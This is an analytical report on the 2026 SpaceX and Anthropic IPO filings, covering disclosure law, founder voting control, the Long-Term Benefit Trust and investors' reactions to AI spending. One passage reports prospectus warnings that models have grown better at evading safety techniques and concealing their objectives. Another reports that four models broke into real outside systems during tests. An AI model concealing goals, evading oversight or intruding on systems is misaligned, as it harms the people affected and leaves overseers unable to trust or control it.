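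## What the filings revealed and who can act on it

In December 2026, most of what outsiders knew about OpenAI's finances came from figures leaked to journalists. SpaceX and Anthropic had by then published audited accounts and hundreds of pages of contracts and warnings as part of their listings, so the public could see far more of how they spend money. But shareholders gained almost no say over that spending, because Musk and Anthropic's founders kept voting control.

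### What a listed company has to disclose

An S-1 must include whatever a reasonable investor would consider important, however embarrassing. The company also has to attach its most important contracts, though it can black out some of the terms, as Anthropic did with the revenue targets in its agreement with Google. After the IPO, the reporting continues:

- Every year, the company publishes audited accounts. SpaceX and Anthropic each have until the end of March 2027 for their first set.
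- Every quarter, it publishes shorter accounts, which auditors check less thoroughly. A newly listed company has 45 days to do this.
- It must report certain major events within four business days, such as the departure of its chief executive or a cyberattack that it considers material.

Auditors do not have to test a new company's internal financial controls until its second annual report, which for both companies means early 2028.

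Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company for their losses if its S-1 misstates or omits something important, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. If an Anthropic share bought for $83 in the IPO were worth $60 at the time of the suit, its buyer could claim $23. Someone who bought at $121 in early December could also claim no more than $23, because damages exclude anything paid above the IPO price. If all 1.13 billion shares in the public offering qualified, claims could reach $26 billion, less whatever part of the fall the company could attribute to other causes.

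In practice, fewer investors could bring claims. In a 2023 case against the software company Slack, the Supreme Court held that investors must show that the faulty document covered their own shares. Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares from the first day of trading, and the S-1 probably didn't cover those. Someone who bought on the exchange may be unable to tell whether it covered hers. SpaceX's bylaws also require arbitration for certain claims. The company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that these rules could limit shareholders' ability to pursue them.

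### What outsiders learned from the filings

In May, twelve days before Anthropic submitted its own draft filing, SpaceX's S-1 disclosed that Anthropic, which was still private, would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute. The contract was too important for SpaceX to leave out, since $15 billion a year was nearly five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment.

SpaceX wrote that it still had enough compute for its own models after promising Anthropic about 325,000 chips under the contract. xAI had evidently built more capacity than it needed at the time, and it would have had little reason to announce this surplus.

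The two companies' filings also revealed xAI's losses and Anthropic's cash flow, dependence on two large customers, and minimum payments under its cloud contracts. The minimum payments were probably the most useful disclosure, because without them an investor could not have worked out how much Anthropic would owe if its revenue stopped growing.

Anthropic had also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The shares were worth $70 billion at the IPO price.

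### Catastrophic risk in a prospectus

Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's did when it went public, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. They warn that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out several more specific warnings:

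- Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could undermine that work.
- The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".
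- The entire insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Mills calls these the wildest IPO risk factors in history. Mowshowitz thought the same document played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. Both are probably right, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild by Anthropic's standards. The statement that AI "could" pose existential risks would be true even if the chance were one in a million, whereas Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

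The length of the warnings is weak evidence of candour. Investors find it harder to sue over a danger the company warned them about, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk but little reason to rank them. The statements about Anthropic's current models are more informative, because a company trying to sell shares would rather not admit that it may be getting worse at checking its own product.

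Anthropic had already published more than the law required on at least one subject, its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The prospectus discloses that four of its models broke into real outside systems during these tests. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. But the company had disclosed the incidents over the summer, and in its own September assessment it had also judged the models' behaviour misaligned and reckless.

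### The risk of political retaliation

Anthropic also warns that its views on AI safety could make it a political target. The company thinks it might face investigations, selectively applied rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The filing does not name President Trump, and Anthropic says it expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

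This risk had partly come true before the filing. As Nolan recounts, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's actions retaliatory, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the label. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

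Investors can use this warning more easily than the one about extinction because they can estimate what losing government customers would cost and follow the court case. Whoever wins, some private customers might delay buying Anthropic's products or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to the filing.

### What the companies still keep to themselves

Anthropic does not say how much it spends on safety or what any single model cost to train. Companies usually group their costs by broad function, so they report safety researchers' pay and computing time as part of general research spending. SpaceX does not publish separate accounts for xAI and X. OpenAI does not have to publish any accounts while it stays private.

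The public also knows little about how Anthropic makes some important decisions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, who says he has seen no explicit rule that management must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, noted that neither the agreement governing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust nor a separate agreement on how some shareholders vote was public.

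These gaps arise partly because securities law serves investors. A company must disclose what might affect their investment, and safety spending may be too small a part of the budget to qualify. Yet someone checking whether Anthropic puts its mission before profit would probably ask for that figure first.

### How Musk controls SpaceX

Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which carry ten. If a company has 99 Class A shares and 11 Class B shares, a founder who owns all the Class B shares has 110 of the 209 votes, a majority, while owning only a tenth of the company.

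Musk keeps 1.3 billion Class B shares only if SpaceX meets goals such as settling Mars, but he can already cast their 13 billion votes. SpaceX had about 11.9 billion other shares after the IPO. If those had all been Class A, with one vote each, he could have outvoted them with these shares alone.

Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board for as long as any Class B shares exist. Musk could therefore sell much of his stake, lose his overall majority and still choose most of the directors, provided he kept more than half of the remaining Class B shares. He is chief executive and chairman. Under stock exchange rules, SpaceX is a "controlled company", so it does not need a mostly independent board, though its audit committee must be fully independent.

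In April, SpaceX agreed an option to buy Cursor, which makes a programming tool, for $60 billion of new Class A shares. At the IPO price, that would be about 444 million shares, or roughly 3% of the company. The purchase would dilute public shareholders, but they could not block it if Musk wanted it.

### One share with 50.1% of the vote

Anthropic's founders have much smaller stakes. Dario Amodei owns about 2% of the company, one of the smallest holdings in decades for a founder taking his company public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Even with ten votes per share, he and his co-founders would not have held a secure majority for long, especially since they have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

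Anthropic instead created a single Class F share, held by a company the seven founders own. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, however many other shares exist. The founders also hold about 240 million Class A shares each, so they have at least 56% of the vote when they vote together. Lichtenberg quotes the S-1's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

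Two events could weaken this control. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of the directors each year.

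### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Public shareholders would not control Anthropic's board. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The Trust is meant to be an independent body whose five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Its members include Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors.

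In the autumn of 2026, the Trust had only three of the six sitting directors because one of its four board seats had been empty since May. Under the pre-IPO rules, as loops explains, the chief executive broke ties. The Trust could have had a majority by filling the seat, but 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, reported that it was still vacant in late October.

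Another rule limits the Trust's power over one of its four seats:

1. The Trust names somebody to this seat, or removes the person in it without alleging misconduct.
2. The board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, can refuse to approve the decision.
3. Anthropic's employees then vote on it.

Control of the board could depend on this seat. The founders fill the other three through their Class F share, so they would have four of the seven votes if the director in the disputed seat sided with them. That is probably what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

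Employees might not vote for caution. Their options and promised shares were worth $236 billion at the IPO price, so a slower company could cost them a lot of money. OpenAI's history also shows that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive can be hard to use. Its board fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. A later review found, however, that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not over AI safety.

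Since its restructuring, OpenAI has had clearer rules about who can stop a model's release. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can remove every director of the company, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and outsiders can see little of how they use these powers. Anthropic's investors can see much more of the business but still can't tell who would make the final decision on a release.

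### What a tenth of the shares would buy

Suppose a pension fund bought a tenth of Anthropic's Class A shares, which would cost roughly $100 billion at the IPO price. On most matters its voting power would be:

share of the vote = 10% × 49.9% = 4.99%

| Decision | What the fund's shares would count for |
|---|---|
| Electing the Trust's four directors | Nothing |
| Electing the other three directors | 4.99% of the vote |
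| Shareholder proposals and most other votes | 4.99% of the vote |
| The same votes if the founders are deadlocked | 10% of the vote |
| Changes to the company's charter that harm Class A shares in particular | 10% of a separate Class A vote |

The last right comes from Delaware law, which normally lets a class of shares vote separately on changes that would damage its rights. This vote would help the fund protect the rights attached to its shares, but would not let it change how much Anthropic spends on compute.

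The fund could still complain in public, sell its shares or go to court. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. When such a company is listed, any shareholder with at least $2 million of stock can sue the directors for failing to balance profit with its public purpose, which for Anthropic is developing AI responsibly. At the IPO price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, far fewer than the fund would own. Winning would be hard, because Delaware courts accept almost any balance that informed directors with no personal interest in the decision could reasonably choose.

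Musk holds 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, and all other shareholders together hold 14.9%. A fund with a tenth of the remaining votes would control about 1.5% of the total, and Musk could outvote it even if every other shareholder joined it.

### Do the listings entrench the founders?

Gill Whitehead, a former head of online safety at Britain's communications regulator, criticised these arrangements in The Economist the day after SpaceX published its S-1. *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* (Whitehead, 2026) called the listings "potentially perilous experiments in corporate governance". She argued that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic had all written their own rules and abandoned the usual protections against unchecked control by one person. Those protections include effective board oversight, pay that takes account of risk and firm succession plans.

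SpaceX fits her description well. Musk can remove the directors who are supposed to oversee him, and nobody can replace him as chief executive without his consent. But he already controlled SpaceX when it was private, so the IPO mostly preserved his power.

No single person controls Anthropic, the Trust elects most of the board, and the company has planned for the founders' departure. But the listing did shift power from investors to founders. Before the IPO, according to loops, outside investors with preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The founders' share now determines who holds that seat. Investors may also have lost a way to remove the Trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June, citing a paper on the two companies' governance, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust's power. Stokel-Walker wrote in November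 that changing the structure would require substantial agreement from several parties.

### Whether protected founders put the mission first

Anthropic responds to such criticism by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted by KSL. Shareholders who could replace the board might demand higher profits each quarter, which could make it harder for the company to delay a dangerous model. SpaceX could make a similar argument for projects such as orbital data centres and Mars, which may take many years to pay off, if they ever do.

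Share returns offer some support for founder control. Technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, according to Ritter's data, which Lichtenberg cites. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on extra votes, so these companies might have done just as well without the extra votes. A high share price also isn't evidence that a company served its mission.

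The Pentagon dispute is better evidence in Anthropic's favor. The founders gave up government business and risked more retaliation rather than drop their limits on surveillance and weapons. But the company was private then and investors were eager to buy, so the dispute doesn't show what the founders would do after a bad quarter on the stock market.

Protection from shareholders also lets founders spend more on compute than shareholders would like, and the Class F share does not oblige them to choose caution. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The company warns that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The Class F share protects the founders from losing a shareholder vote, but not from losing to rivals,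 which they still expect to happen if they fall behind.

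## How investors have judged the spending so far

Musk and Anthropic's founders can win almost any shareholder vote, but they don't control their companies' share prices. Investors who dislike the spending can sell, and the lower price might restrain a company even if nobody votes against its directors.

### How a low share price could restrain spending

The share price most directly affects the cost of raising new money. SpaceX had about 13.16 billion shares after its IPO. The table shows how much equity it would have to give up to raise $50 billion at its June peak price, at its IPO price, and at roughly the price its shares fell to in August.

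| Share price | New shares needed | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|
| $211 (June peak) | 237m | 1.8% |
| $135 (IPO) | 370m | 2.7% |
| $108 (August) | 463m | 3.4% |

Existing shareholders would give up nearly twice as much of SpaceX at $108 a share as at the peak, but the difference is only 1.6% of the company. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can still raise very large sums after its shares have halved. Acquisitions paid for in stock also take more shares when the share price is lower. At $60 billion, the price of Cursor, an acquisition takes 284 million shares at $211 and 556 million at $108.

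A low share price also makes it harder to pay staff in stock. If SpaceX had promised an engineer 1,000 shares at the peak, they would have been worth $211,000 then and $108,000 in August. The company would have to give her almost as many shares again, pay her more cash or risk losing her to a competitor.

A low share price may also make borrowing more expensive, because a company in trouble would raise less by selling shares to repay its lenders.

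Investors' reactions matter little to SpaceX until it needs something from them. It had just raised $86 billion, so it could ignore its share price for a while. Musk has a personal reason to care about the price because part of his pay depends on SpaceX's market value, but this would motivate him to cut spending only if investors reward cuts.

### SpaceX's results in August

SpaceX published its first results as a listed company on 4 August. Second-quarter revenue was $7.81 billion, up 92% from a year earlier and above the $6.93 billion analysts expected. The operating loss shrank from $970 million to $143 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). But capital expenditure was $18.4 billion, more than six times as much as a year earlier, and $15.8 billion of it went on AI. The shares fell 8% in after-hours trading.

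Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots*, reported that analysts had expected $13.2 billion of capital expenditure. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told her that the shares were down because AI spending was "more than double what was expected". That seems exaggerated. Ten days later, two other S&P analysts, Patra and Kapadia (2026), in *SpaceX postQ*, put AI spending at 47.5% above expectations, which implies a forecast of about $10.7 billion.

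The fall was also less dramatic than it sounds. The shares had risen 9.4% to $125.33 that day before the results came out, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Patra and Kapadia put the fall after the results at 14%, which would have taken the price to about $108, only about 6% below where it was the day before the results.

Still, investors seem to have been reacting to SpaceX and not to the market as a whole. Interactive investor's *SpaceX left behind as US stocks rally* reports that SpaceX's shares fell on a day when American indexes rose.

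SpaceX insiders could sell 911.5 million shares for the first time two days after the results. The company had sold only 639 million shares in its IPO, so the number the public could trade might more than double. Traders had already borrowed and sold about 35% of the tradable shares to bet on a fall, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Some investors may have sold because they expected many more shares to reach the market, whatever they thought of the spending. The shares did not crash, and by 14 August they had rebounded.

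That quarter, investors seem to have objected to AI spending that had not yet produced much revenue. Gerut noted that they marked down Alphabet and Tesla and rewarded Microsoft and Amazon, which were also spending heavily but had faster revenue growth and large backlogs of orders.

### Where the October profit came from

SpaceX's shares rose after its next results, on 20 October, even though capital expenditure had grown again. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, against a forecast of $12.86 billion, and an operating profit of $2.79 billion. Revenue in the AI segment, which SpaceX had renamed Super Intelligence, nearly tripled from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion, and the segment moved from a loss to a profit.

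The AI profit was small. Starlink's segment earned $2.37 billion of the operating profit, leaving $0.42 billion for AI and rockets together. If rockets broke even, AI earned less than 6 cents per dollar of revenue. If rockets lost money, as they did in 2025, AI earned a bit more. SpaceX's net profit was $4.4 billion, but at least $1.6 billion of that came from outside its ordinary operations.

Very little of the AI profit can have come from SpaceX's own models. In the second quarter, renting out compute brought in $1.6 billion, while everything else in the segment, including advertising on X and Grok subscriptions, brought in about $1 billion. SpaceX credited the growth mainly to its cloud contracts, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*. Even if the other businesses doubled their revenue to $2 billion in the third quarter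 and Cursor added another $1 billion, rent would still have made up $4.6 billion of the segment's $7.56 billion in revenue, or about 60%. Without rent, the segment would have had far too little revenue to cover the costs of developing Grok.

Anthropic was probably SpaceX's largest tenant. A customer SpaceX calls "Customer B", which The Next Web thinks is probably Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, or about $1.5 billion. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, and SpaceX's AI revenue rose by $5.0 billion. SpaceX probably supplied much of that compute, though the exact match is a coincidence because Google and Cursor also contributed to SpaceX's growth. If so, some of Anthropic's spending added both to its own operating loss and to SpaceX's AI profit.

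SpaceX's outlook also depends on Anthropic. The company forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending* (2026). At the rate due to take effect in December, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, more than 25% of that revenue. Starting in January, Anthropic can give notice to end the agreement.

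The shares may also have risen because some buyers were thinking about a possible merger with Tesla, Musk's electric car company, and not about AI. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Posts $4.4 Billion Profit as Capital Spending Exceeds Revenue* (2026) reported that Musk backed the possible merger alongside the results, though the two companies had not agreed on any terms.

### Whether the August fall changed SpaceX's plans

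If the August fall had disciplined SpaceX, the company should have spent less afterwards, or at least planned to.

| 2026 | Capital expenditure | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $10.1bn | $7.7bn |
| Second quarter | $18.4bn | $15.8bn |
| Third quarter | $19.6bn | $16.4bn |
| Fourth quarter, as planned in October | $35–40bn | Not given |

Spending grew by only 7% in the third quarter, after growing by 82% in the second. The plan to double it in the fourth quarter suggests that the slowdown had more to do with when chips and buildings arrived than with restraint. On the August call, SpaceX's executives had told investors to expect the same spending or more, according to Semafor's *SpaceX shares sink after execs promise more spending*.

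Analysts raised their forecasts in response to SpaceX's spending. Before the August results, they expected capital expenditure of $48.7 billion for all of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX had spent $48.1 billion by the end of September. By October, forecasts had risen to about $70 billion, while the company's own plan implied $83 billion to $88 billion.

In August, SpaceX's management was aiming for up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling capacity by the end of 2027, although Patra and Kapadia wrote that about 15 gigawatts was more realistic. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of compute at the time. At the typical $10 billion per gigawatt for buildings and power, reaching 15 gigawatts would cost about $136 billion, excluding chips.

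SpaceX could argue that it had spent differently by renting out its data centres instead of keeping them all for Grok, but its share price didn't cause that change. It signed its contracts with Anthropic in May and Google in June, before the August results. The October rise may have encouraged it to build more data centres to rent out, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually mean by shareholder discipline.

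Pressure from lenders was more evident. In October, SpaceX was negotiating about $40 billion of debt to buy Nvidia chips. *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites reports of an expected yield of 7.75% on debt secured by the chips and 8.3% on the riskiest part. SpaceX's bonds earlier in the year had carried rates of 5.35% to 6.65%. Talks about the price of the new debt had reopened because credit markets were volatile. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, describes the company as stuck between mature giants such as Google and startups such as OpenAI.

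The comparison isn't exact, because a special-purpose vehicle would owe the new debt, while SpaceX itself owed the bonds. The extra cost was also small relative to the spending. On $40 billion, the difference between 7.75% and 6.65% is $440 million a year, about 1% of what SpaceX planned to spend in the fourth quarter alone.

SpaceX had almost $90 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of September. That was enough for a little over two quarters of capital expenditure at the planned rate, not counting cash from customers, so it could wait for better terms, but not for long. A low share price in 2027 could therefore affect its plans much more than the low price in August did. Analysts expect its debt to reach $350 billion by 2029, according to Gerut, so lenders may also have more influence by then.

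### Anthropic's first eleven trading days

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the IPO price of $83, then fell close to $97 within about half an hour. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported that they closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price. Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close.

Anthropic would have raised nearly $16 billion more if it had sold the new shares in its IPO at that closing price. The IPO price therefore looked low, but only for a few days.

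| Date | Price | Compared with the IPO price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 | +50% |

The low and the 30 November close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The shares gained 15.9% that day. Within 17 minutes of the start of trading on 4 December, they set a record and then fell to $114.44, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

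Anthropic's fully diluted value rose by about $900 billion from the low to the record, in less than two weeks. The company published no accounts in that time. Its third-quarter figures and most of its compute commitments had been public since 2 November. Investors had therefore learned little about its spending that could explain either the fall or the recovery.

Investors also had other news to react to. AiSeek links the rebound to a debate about Anthropic's growth and spending and about proposals to slow some AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported that on 3 December investors were weighing warnings about the cryptography that protects the internet. An investor who takes such news as a sign of more capable models might buy the shares without having changed her mind about the compute bill.

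Anthropic's public offering covered about 1.13 billion shares, or 6% of the fully diluted total, and having so few shares trading probably makes the price more volatile. In November, Altman said demand for AI shares far outstripped supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). He had an interest in saying so because he plans to sell some in 2027, but he may well be right. If so, the price partly reflects scarcity and could drop when staff and early investors are free to sell more.

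### The autumn fall in AI shares

Anthropic listed while share prices were falling. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all shares on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies' shares did worse, losing a quarter of its value over October and November. On the day Anthropic began trading, the Nasdaq Composite fell another 2.3%, and the main US indexes reached seven-month lows.

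Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were worried about the financing of AI, the returns on AI spending, and the chance that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. The first two worries are judgements on the spending, but the third is a political risk that could lower share prices even if every data centre were a good investment.

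This makes it difficult to read a single company's price. The usual method is to subtract the part of the change that the market explains:

company's own change = change in its shares − (sensitivity × change in the market)

Sensitivity is how far a company's shares normally move when the market moves by 1%. The exact number hardly matters for SpaceX in August, because its shares fell while the market rose. The market's movement therefore explains none of the fall, and the shares would probably have fallen further if the market had not risen.

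Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day while the Nasdaq fell 2.3%. Adjusted for the market's fall, the rise was about 19% if the shares' sensitivity to the Nasdaq was 1, and about 24% if it was 3. Analysts normally estimate this sensitivity from years of prices, and Anthropic had none. The 17% also depends on the $83 offer price that the company and its banks chose, so it may show mainly that they set the price low.

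A better estimate of sensitivity would not fully solve the problem. If the Nasdaq fell because investors doubted that AI spending would pay off, subtracting the market's fall removes the judgement being measured. Anthropic's own filings, with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments, may have contributed to those doubts.

On the morning of 2 December, Anthropic was up 5.7%, while among its suppliers AMD was up 2.5% and Nvidia was down 1.4%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). Investors were evidently distinguishing between AI companies, but prices from one morning don't show whether they approved of Anthropic's spending.

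### Whether the companies are worth their price

At the 3 December closing price, Anthropic's fully diluted value was about $2.2 trillion, or 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Hobbs, the fund manager who had found even the IPO valuation too high, cited uncertainty about the size of the market and what protects the company from competitors. Ken Fisher, a billionaire investor, warned against buying in the IPO or just after it because better chances to buy often come later, Krudy reported. A better chance came within days, but the price stayed below $83 only briefly.

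To justify a $2.2 trillion valuation, Anthropic would need roughly $73 billion in yearly profit, assuming investors eventually pay 30 times profit, as they might for a strong but slower-growing company. At a 30% profit margin, that would require about $243 billion in yearly revenue, around 3.6 times the third-quarter pace.

| Revenue growth | Time to reach $243bn a year |
|---|---|
| 47% a quarter, as in the third quarter | 10 months |
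| 100% a year | Under 2 years |
| 36% a year | 4 years |
| 20% a year | 7 years |

The shares look cheap at the top of the table, but at the bottom, investors would earn nothing for the seven years it would take the company to grow enough to justify today's price. The profit margin matters as much as growth. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, and if it never rose above that, the company would need revenue of nearly $490 billion to justify that price.

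Critics also question the quality of SpaceX's revenue. Cory Johnson of Epistrophy Capital Research said the IPO had been about "hopes and dreams" and noted that some of the company's revenue came from renting out data centres (Michigan Public, *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth*, 2026). Rent from a competitor that can leave with 90 days' notice deserves a lower valuation than subscriptions to a successful model.

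Investors buying SpaceX shares think the company can build data centres faster and more cheaply than others and find tenants afterwards. Analysts at the investment bank Clear Street made this argument in August and kept their buy rating, according to Mexico Business News' *SpaceX Falls 10% as AI Spending Weighs on Outlook*. Even they don't expect SpaceX to have positive free cash flow until 2030.

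Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives a much more dramatic version of the buyers' case. An early draft of the S-1 put the cost of the first two clusters at SpaceX's Colossus II site at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Morningstar calculates that Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month would cover SpaceX's investment in under a month.

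That estimate is almost certainly too optimistic. A benchmark of roughly $11 million per megawatt covers buildings and power supply but not chips. The earlier estimate put Anthropic's original contract at about 0.44 gigawatts, and chips and equipment for that would cost about $17.6 billion. Adding $1.2 billion for the cheap buildings brings the total to $18.8 billion, or 15 months of rent before electricity and other running costs. That is still a fast return, close to the executives' claim that AI spending turns into revenue within a year. But Anthropic would have to stay for well over a year for its rent to cover these costs, and its contract lets it leave long before that.

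### How far Uber is a precedent

The Economist cites Uber as a precedent for a lossmaking company going public. Uber sold its shares at $45 in May 2019, and they closed below that price on the first day. They took about four years to get back above $45 for good.

SpaceX fits the early part of this history, since its shares were below their IPO price within two months. Uber shows that a well-known company can survive years of investors pushing down its share price. In 2020 Uber laid off about a quarter of its staff and gave up its self-driving car business. But the pandemic had just reduced demand for rides, so these cuts are weak evidence that a low share price makes a company spend less.

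In other ways the comparison fails:

- Uber's revenue grew by 26% in 2019. Anthropic's grew by 47% in a single quarter, so it could grow into its valuation much faster, or disappoint investors much more suddenly.
- Uber lost much of its money on discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers, which it could reduce within weeks. Anthropic has promised minimum payments to cloud companies into the 2030s, and SpaceX can't get its money back from a data centre it has already built.
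- Uber's shares carried one vote each, and its founder had already lost his job as chief executive. Investors who were tired of the losses could threaten to replace the board. At SpaceX and Anthropic they can mostly only sell.

Uber also needed relatively little money. It raised $8.1 billion in its IPO and could wait out years of low share prices partly because it owned few of the cars its drivers used. In the last quarter of 2026 alone, SpaceX planned to spend more than four times what Uber raised in its IPO.
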